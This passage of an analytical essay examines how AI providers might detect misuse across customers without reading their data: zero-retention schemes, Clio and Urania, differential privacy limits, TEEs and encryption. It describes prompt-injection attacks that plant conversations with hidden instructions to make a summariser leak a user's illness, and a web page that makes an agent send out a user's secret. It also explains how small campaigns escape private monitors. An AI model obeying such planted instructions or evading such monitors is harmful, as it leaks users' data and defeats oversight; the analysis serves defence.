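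Images of child sexual abuse are an exception to OpenAI's promise that its staff will not see content. US law requires the company to report apparent abuse images, so it keeps any image its systems flag, even for customers with ZDR, for manual review and reporting. Private Safety Processing does not change this. An OpenAI reviewer could therefore see a hospital's clinical photograph of a child if the systems wrongly flagged it. The exception is workable partly because a single image can establish the offence. A similar exception for hacking would have to cover long stretches of ordinary work, because each request may look innocent on its own.

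### What "zero" leaves in place

Commenting on OpenAI's preview in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, argues that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it remembers something over time. In both new systems, "zero" can only describe what the provider keeps, because a log still exists. The customer may have to hold a log that it would previously have deleted. The customer's opponents in a lawsuit can ask a court for that log, and intruders can steal it.

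Anthropic's documentation now answers part of the criticism by distinguishing "Legacy ZDR" from "EFS ZDR" and listing which features each covers. Several features fall outside both arrangements. Anthropic may keep data from its code execution tool for up to 30 days, and it keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. The newer versions of its web search and web fetch tools also fall outside by default because they run code to filter results. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on the API to block such features, so an engineer who updates a search tool could move data outside the arrangement without noticing.

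It is less clear what happens to flagged content. According to Anthropic's documentation, the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years "even with" ZDR. That passage does not mention EFS, but the same page treats EFS as a form of ZDR. The allowance is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's report that Anthropic keeps no copies after the transfer. A bank should settle this in its contract before relying on either statement.

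It is also unclear whether a person can ever review the conversations. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic's nor the cloud providers' staff can do so. But one endorsement in Anthropic's announcement comes from an organisation whose members helped to define "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". This implies that such conditions exist, or at least that the banks discussed them, but Anthropic does not list any.

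### Who pays, and who can check

Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage, reading, writing and data transfer. These bills are likely to be modest. Suppose a large bank runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, each with fifty requests that grow steadily to 100,000 tokens. Storing every request in full takes about 10 megabytes per session, or 30 terabytes over 30 days. At two cents per gigabyte per month, that costs about $600 a month. If the cloud company charges nine cents per gigabyte to move data out and the software reads everything once, transfers add about $2,700 a month. The two full-time reviewers in the alert calculation would cost considerably more.

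Gogia makes the same point about investigations, arguing that zero retention moves forensic work to the customer instead of removing it. The companies answer that customers asked for this. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's security chief, says the design gave the bank exactly what it requested: logs in its own environment, under its own keys, with Anthropic running the detection. In the CBINEWS article, Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner says such systems may make it easier for banks and health-care companies to adopt AI.

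That answer is convincing for Wells Fargo, which already employs people to investigate alarms, but less so for a small company with equally sensitive data. The endorsements are also poor evidence that the monitoring works, because the companies that gave them helped design it or plan to use it, and none of them describes an attack that EFS caught.

Customers give up some functions too. Under EFS ZDR, they cannot submit new jobs to the service for large batches of requests or run sessions on Anthropic's hosted agent service, although Anthropic says that EFS does not change the model's behaviour, price or rate limits. With the most capable models, using a customer-managed key also disables structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format that other software can read. A company whose products depend on these functions would have to rewrite part of those products or accept the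 30-day rule.

Gogia considers the design entirely feasible and verification the difficult part. Neither the two announcements nor Pogorelec's report on the EFS beta mentions an independent audit of the monitoring. A customer such as a bank can inspect its storage logs to see when the software read its data, and open a Safety Case to confirm that it contains no prompts. But the customer cannot see what happens to the data after the software has read it, or whether the software looks for anything beyond the misuse that Anthropic describes.

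An auditor would need access to the running system to answer those questions, and would need to stage attacks to find out how many the monitor misses. Trusted execution environments could let outsiders confirm which software reads the logs, but they would not show how well that software detects misuse.

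## Computing on many customers' data without exposing it

A provider may be able to compare customers without anyone reading what they wrote. It could show its staff only summaries of large groups, run the comparison inside hardware its staff cannot inspect, or compute on data that stays encrypted. These methods differ in how small an attack they can detect, how much they cost, and whom customers still have to trust.

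### Summaries of large groups

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model summarises each conversation and is instructed to leave out private details. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and sorts them into clusters. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short description. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a final model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

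Clio has found coordinated misuse. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found the accounts were working together to produce spam. In another, many accounts used the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Some groups of accounts varied their format enough to evade a search for matching text.

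However, Anthropic made these discoveries without Clio's full privacy protections. For safety work, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. A few of those staff then read the flagged conversations. The cases are therefore good evidence that comparing accounts works, but not that it works with the full protections on. They also provide little evidence about isolated business customers, because Clio left out trusted organisations with zero data retention. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is no use for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

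With its protections on, Clio can still show a provider which kinds of misuse exist and where the provider's classifiers fail. It revealed that Anthropic's safety classifiers were wrongly flagging security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Fixing such errors helps honest security companies, and Anthropic can do it without identifying anyone.

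Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic (2026) reports that three outside research groups used it in the spring to study about 250,000 conversations, seeing only categories and percentages. When a category reveals misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its safety team. Anthropic promises in *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* that these insights never concern a particular customer's behaviour. A provider that keeps such a promise cannot use the insights to identify the three invented firms.

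### Planting conversations to expose one user

A minimum cluster size protects a user only if the rest of the cluster is genuine. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) exploited this weakness in a copy of Clio they ran themselves. Their hypothetical attacker knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the person's illness. With a minimum cluster size of 50, the attacker planted 49 conversations that resembled the target's. The cluster would reach the minimum only if the target's conversation joined it. The attacker also hid instructions in the planted conversations telling the summarising model to include the illness in its description.

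When Clio ran on Claude models, the attack identified the illness of 39 out of 100 synthetic patients. A strong model that guessed from the known details alone got 22 right. A more cautious version of the attack abstained in most cases but was right every time it named an illness. The attack also recovered a company's API key from 56 of 100 synthetic coding requests, given only the company's name and the type of app it was building.

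In a further test, Clio's automated privacy check caught none of the 163 summaries from which the attackers extracted an illness, and gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score. Its rationale was that age, gender and a common illness do not identify anyone, although together they did.

The attack weakens as the number of conversations grows. With 100,000 conversations instead of 1,000, it succeeded against only 2 percent of targets, even though the attacker knew five symptoms. Anthropic also had Imperial College London audit the data it shared with researchers, and the auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit did not consider an outsider who plants conversations and then reads the published results. Planting conversations seems practical, since Anthropic's own misuse reports describe thousands of fake accounts.

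### What differential privacy adds

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee that does not rely on a model to identify private information. A computation is ε-differentially private per account if adding or removing any one account changes the probability of every possible result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.65 when ε is 0.5. Software usually achieves this by adding random noise to counts. The guarantee holds even if an attacker planted all the other data.

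*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), built at Google, is a differentially private version of Clio. It calculates cluster centres with added noise, then adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model chooses up to five keywords from a prepared list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. A model then writes the summary from those keywords alone, so instructions hidden in a conversation never reach it.

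The noise in Urania removes detail. Liu and colleagues found that the share of topics surviving from an ordinary Clio-style summary fell from 72 percent at their weakest privacy setting to 8 percent at their strongest, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. They could not tell which topics had disappeared. If rare topics disappear first, as seems likely, Urania loses the ones that matter most for finding misuse.

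Urania resisted the planted conversations better than Clio did. When the cautious attack named an illness, it was correct every time against Clio and 15 to 51 percent of the time against Urania with ε at 25, depending on the models. But an ε of 25 allows a single conversation to change a probability by a factor of about 72 billion, so the formal guarantee is almost meaningless at that setting, and a useful one needs a much smaller ε.

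### Why strong privacy hides small campaigns

Suppose a detector compares all accounts, its only output is an alarm, and that output is ε-differentially private per account. If there is no campaign, it raises a false alarm with probability α. Adding one campaign account can raise the probability of an alarm to at most e^ε × α. Adding a second multiplies that limit by e^ε again. For a campaign of k accounts, therefore,

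probability of catching the campaign ≤ e^(kε) × α.

The table applies this formula with ε at 0.5 and one false alarm in 10,000 runs.

| Accounts in the campaign | Highest possible chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016% |
| 3, as in the three-firm attack | 0.045% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 16, if each of the Iranian operator's organisations had one account | 30% |
| 20 | No useful limit |

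A detector that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random once in 10,000 runs would catch 0.01 percent of campaigns. At the same false-alarm rate, the best possible private detector would catch a five-account campaign only about 12 times as often, so its alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at most 12. If the odds of a campaign were one in a million before the alarm, they would be no more than 12 in a million after it.

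Better models or clustering cannot overcome this limit. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains that such limits apply to every method that meets the definition, and that some methods perform worse than the limit allows. At 20 accounts the formula gives more than 100 percent, so detection is no longer ruled out, but it isn't guaranteed either. Many systems, including Urania, use a slightly looser definition that adds a small allowance, δ. *Tight Bounds for Differentially Private Anonymized Histograms* (2021) gives the corresponding formula for groups. With δ at 1 in 100,000, the ceiling for five accounts rises only from 0.12 to 0.14 percent.

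The limit also depends on what the guarantee protects. Urania protects single conversations, so three firms with 20 conversations each would count as 60 units, and the formula would no longer restrict detection. But a business customer wants protection for everything it does, across all its accounts. Under such a guarantee, the three firms count as three units, however many sessions they run. The guarantee most useful to customers therefore also makes an attack spread thinly across several of them hardest to detect.

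Frequent reporting makes the problem worse because the ε values of separate reports add up. If a provider promises a total ε of 0.5 over a month and publishes daily reports, each report can have an ε of only about 0.017.

Fraud researchers have met the same conflict. The survey *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022) calls fraud detection and differential privacy "intrinsically conflicting", since one looks for unusual records and the other conceals them. *Differential Privacy for Anomaly Detection* (Ezzeddine, Saad and colleagues, 2024) tested several detection methods and datasets and found that differential privacy significantly reduced accuracy.

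Giving suspicious records less protection, as *DPOAD* (2022) does, can reduce the conflict. *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (2015) gives the formal guarantee only to people outside the group that investigators are looking for. Its algorithms search a social network for members of that group, for example by counting short paths between people. In experiments on real networks, the algorithms found almost as many members as ordinary searches did. A provider could likewise start from a few banned accounts and look for others close to them. But an honest security company often resembles an attacker, so it could lose its protection.

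Differential privacy is better suited to questions about customers as a group. *PrivCert* (2026), for instance, releases a statement only if a noisy count shows that enough records support it. A provider could use this method to report that at least 200 customers had received password-testing scripts, without revealing which ones.

### Hardware that the provider cannot look into

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner and operating system cannot read. It can hide data from the provider's staff without adding noise. Newer versions cover a whole virtual machine and the graphics processors that run a language model.

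Customers can use remote attestation to check which program is running inside the TEE. The hardware computes a hash of the software and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The customer's software checks the signature, compares the hash with the one it expects, and opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. If the provider has changed even one line of the program, the hash will be different and the customer's software can refuse to send anything.

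Attestation does not show that a program is well behaved, since a program whose code sends every prompt to the provider could still pass the check. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* with CORDE, a system for running agents inside a TEE. Before CORDE releases anything derived from a user's data, it records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read. A second TEE keeps the log and numbers its entries, so the user can tell if any are missing. CORDE also ties the agent to a specific log, which stops the provider from writing to one log and showing the user another.

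Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with an agent that held a secret for its user. When the user asked for a café's opening hours, a hidden instruction on the web page made the agent send the secret to another address. CORDE did not prevent the leak, but the user could find it in the log. A second agent inside the TEE then read the saved conversation and told the provider what had caused the leak without revealing the secret.

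A similar investigator could help with appeals. In the earlier example, the law firm that OpenAI wrongly suspended could let an agent inside a TEE read its privileged sessions and report only a conclusion. But the agent is a language model, so it can make mistakes, and a dishonest customer could plant instructions for it in the conversations it reads.

The log adds little delay. Over 723 tasks that required frequent calls to outside services, the average time rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44 percent. The runs with and without the log both took place inside a TEE, so this figure excludes any delay the TEE adds. Three small servers could record about 877 disclosures a second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once.

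CORDE does not compare customers. Shiina and colleagues do not address combining data from several users, and their software rejects any computation that would mix two users' data. A safety signal sent to the provider is also a disclosure, so it would appear in the log and alert an attacker.

### A sketch of cross-customer detection in a TEE

A TEE could in principle run a monitor that reads several customers' records together. The design below is a sketch, not an existing product.

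All the customers would have to agree on the same program, because it would read all their records. The provider could let an independent auditor examine the code and then publish its hash. Each customer would encrypt its records so that only a program with that hash could decrypt them. Brown and colleagues' monitor could then run inside the TEE and keep its clusters and suspicious entries in protected memory.

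Updates would be difficult, because every new version has a new hash. If a bank took a month to approve each version, attackers would have a month to exploit any weakness the update fixed. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists software updates, appeals and trust boundaries among the challenges of using TEEs for safety checks. One compromise would be to require approval for any change to what can leave the TEE, but let the provider update the detection instructions more freely. Customers would then have less control over what the monitor looks for.

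The program would also have to limit its outputs. It could release nothing until the combined evidence from a group of accounts passed a threshold, and then release only the accounts' names and the category and severity of the suspected misuse. In the three-firm attack, the provider would learn that the three customers seemed to be carrying out one intrusion, but not which manufacturer they were attacking. That would be far more useful than three unconnected signals.

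Even short signals can leak a customer's data if a program sends enough of them. A signal with one of eight categories and one of four severities can take 32 forms, so it can carry five bits of information. A program built to leak data could encode about 625 characters of a customer's text in 1,000 signals a day. Shiina and colleagues note that OpenAI's Private Safety Processing limits each signal but that cumulative leakage from repeated reviews remains an open problem. The sketched system would therefore also need to cap the total number of signals.

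Someone who can see the alerts might also try to single out a customer. Suppose a bank is secretly advising on the purchase of a chip maker. A dishonest employee of the provider could open two fake accounts, have their agents probe the chip maker's systems, and wait to see whether the monitor adds the bank to the group. The employee could also run the same comparison with and without the bank's records and look for a difference. To make such attacks harder, the program could run only fixed comparisons on a fixed schedule, and count only customers with verified identities towards the minimum group size. Adding enough noise to rule out these attacks would again limit the detection of small campaigns.

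An independent auditor could see every disclosure immediately, and customers could see it after a delay. The delay would avoid giving suspected attackers an early warning, but honest customers would have to rely on the auditor in the meantime.

A shared TEE could also compare records from several providers. Anthropic, Amazon and Google could each send it encrypted records without reading one another's. This could restore some of the evidence they lose when an attacker buys access to the same model from all three.

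Customers would still have to trust the hardware maker. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) notes that TEEs do not protect against compromised supply chains or side-channel attacks, in which an intruder infers secrets from effects such as timing. Pooling the records would increase the damage, because one flaw could expose every participating customer. Customers would also depend on the code auditor, because CORDE's automated checks cover only part of its program and people have to review the rest.

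### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The server adds and multiplies encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted result, which only the data's owner can read. The owner doesn't have to trust the server's hardware or software to keep the data secret, but a dishonest server could still return a wrong answer. The server can also see how much data it receives and which model it runs.

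A language model needs many operations besides addition and multiplication, so engineers have to approximate them with long formulas. The server can also multiply encrypted numbers only a limited number of times before it must refresh them, which is slow. Agyemang and colleagues put the total slowdown at 10,000 to 100,000 times for models with more than 100 million parameters.

In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2026) made encrypted computation much faster. They used several GPUs to run BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, on encrypted text in 8.8 seconds, about nine times faster than earlier GPU software. Llama3-8B, a larger model, took 43 seconds to process an encrypted prompt and begin its answer. It would have needed 112 terabytes of memory, but they compressed this about a hundredfold.

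At these speeds, checking a million sessions a day once each would take about 102 such multi-GPU systems running around the clock with BERT-Base, or about 500 with Llama3-8B. This assumes that each session fits into one run, but agent sessions are often too long for that. A provider might accept the cost for a few very sensitive customers, but probably not for all its traffic.

Even with faster computers, only someone with the key could read the result. If criminals run the IT support firm and hold its key, the provider would have to ask them to decrypt an alert about their own activity. To compare records encrypted under different customers' keys, the customers would also need a shared key or a way to decrypt the result jointly, and an attacker could refuse to take part.

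Multi-party computation avoids this problem by splitting each piece of data between servers run by different organisations. The next table shows how two servers could count the customers whose agents contacted the manufacturer. Each customer's value is 1 for yes or 0 for no. Software splits it into two random-looking numbers whose sum, keeping only the last two digits, equals the value.

| Customer | True value | Server A receives | Server B receives |
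|---|---|---|---|
| Web-design studio | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| IT support firm | 1 | 82 | 19 |
| Backup company | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Bakery | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total, last two digits | 3 | 74 | 29 |

Neither server can tell which customers contacted the manufacturer. When they add their totals, 74 and 29, they get 103, and the last two digits give the correct count of 3. Real systems use much larger numbers. If the count passed a threshold, a further computation could reveal the customers' names.

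An attacker who prepared its own numbers could report 0. To prevent this, the provider's servers could split the data while processing the readable request, then delete the request. Customers would have to trust that the request was deleted and that the two organisations never combined their numbers. Storing even these numbers would break a strict promise to retain no data.

Counting is fast with multi-party computation, but running a whole language model this way is 100 to 1,000 times slower than running it normally, according to Agyemang and colleagues. Like private set intersection, the method is therefore best suited to exact matches. A count alone would also flag popular websites. The servers could add up suspicion scores instead of ones and zeros, but a model would have to calculate those scores before the provider deleted the request.

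Cryptography may also help with appeals. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing the evidence, so a law firm might be able to prove to the provider that its sessions were harmless without showing them. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that this is impossible in general when the check depends on an outside judgement, such as an expert's opinion, but possible if the expert cryptographically signs each answer. The expert still sees whatever they are asked to judge, so the law firm would need someone allowed to see privileged material.

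### What a flag can still reveal

Deleting the text of a request and keeping only its embedding may not keep the text private. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box*, found that attackers could reconstruct more than 97.5 percent of the tokens in a text from the unprotected embeddings a model produces for each token as it works. A single embedding of a whole session contains much less detail, but it must still reveal the subject to be useful for clustering. Huang and colleagues reduced the reconstruction rate to 1.34 percent by adding fresh random numbers to each embedding before it left a TEE, but this also stops anyone outside the TEE from using the embeddings to compare customers.

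Removing names and other sensitive details before the comparison protects less than it seems to. Agyemang and colleagues answered simple requests on the user's own machine. They redacted sensitive details from the remaining requests and rephrased them. About 31 percent of the sensitive items in proprietary code still leaked at least in part. Redaction can also remove evidence a monitor needs, such as the manufacturer's name that connects the three firms.

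The fact that two customers' activity matches can itself be confidential. Suppose two law firms are advising the buyer and the seller in an unannounced takeover, and their agents both search the same company's systems for documents. A monitor might mistake this for a coordinated break-in and alert the provider's staff. Even if the alert named only the two firms and included nothing about the documents, the staff would learn that the firms were working on something together. Anyone who knew the firms' usual clients might then guess that a takeover was planned.

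With all of these methods, customers also have to trust whoever wrote the classifier. Attestation can prove that the agreed classifier ran, but not that it judges people correctly, and hiding the content makes mistakes harder to notice. Anthropic had this problem in its pilot with outside researchers. A badly worded question could put conversations in misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The researchers first tested their questions on public chats, but some questions that worked well on those chats gave misleading results on real Claude conversations.
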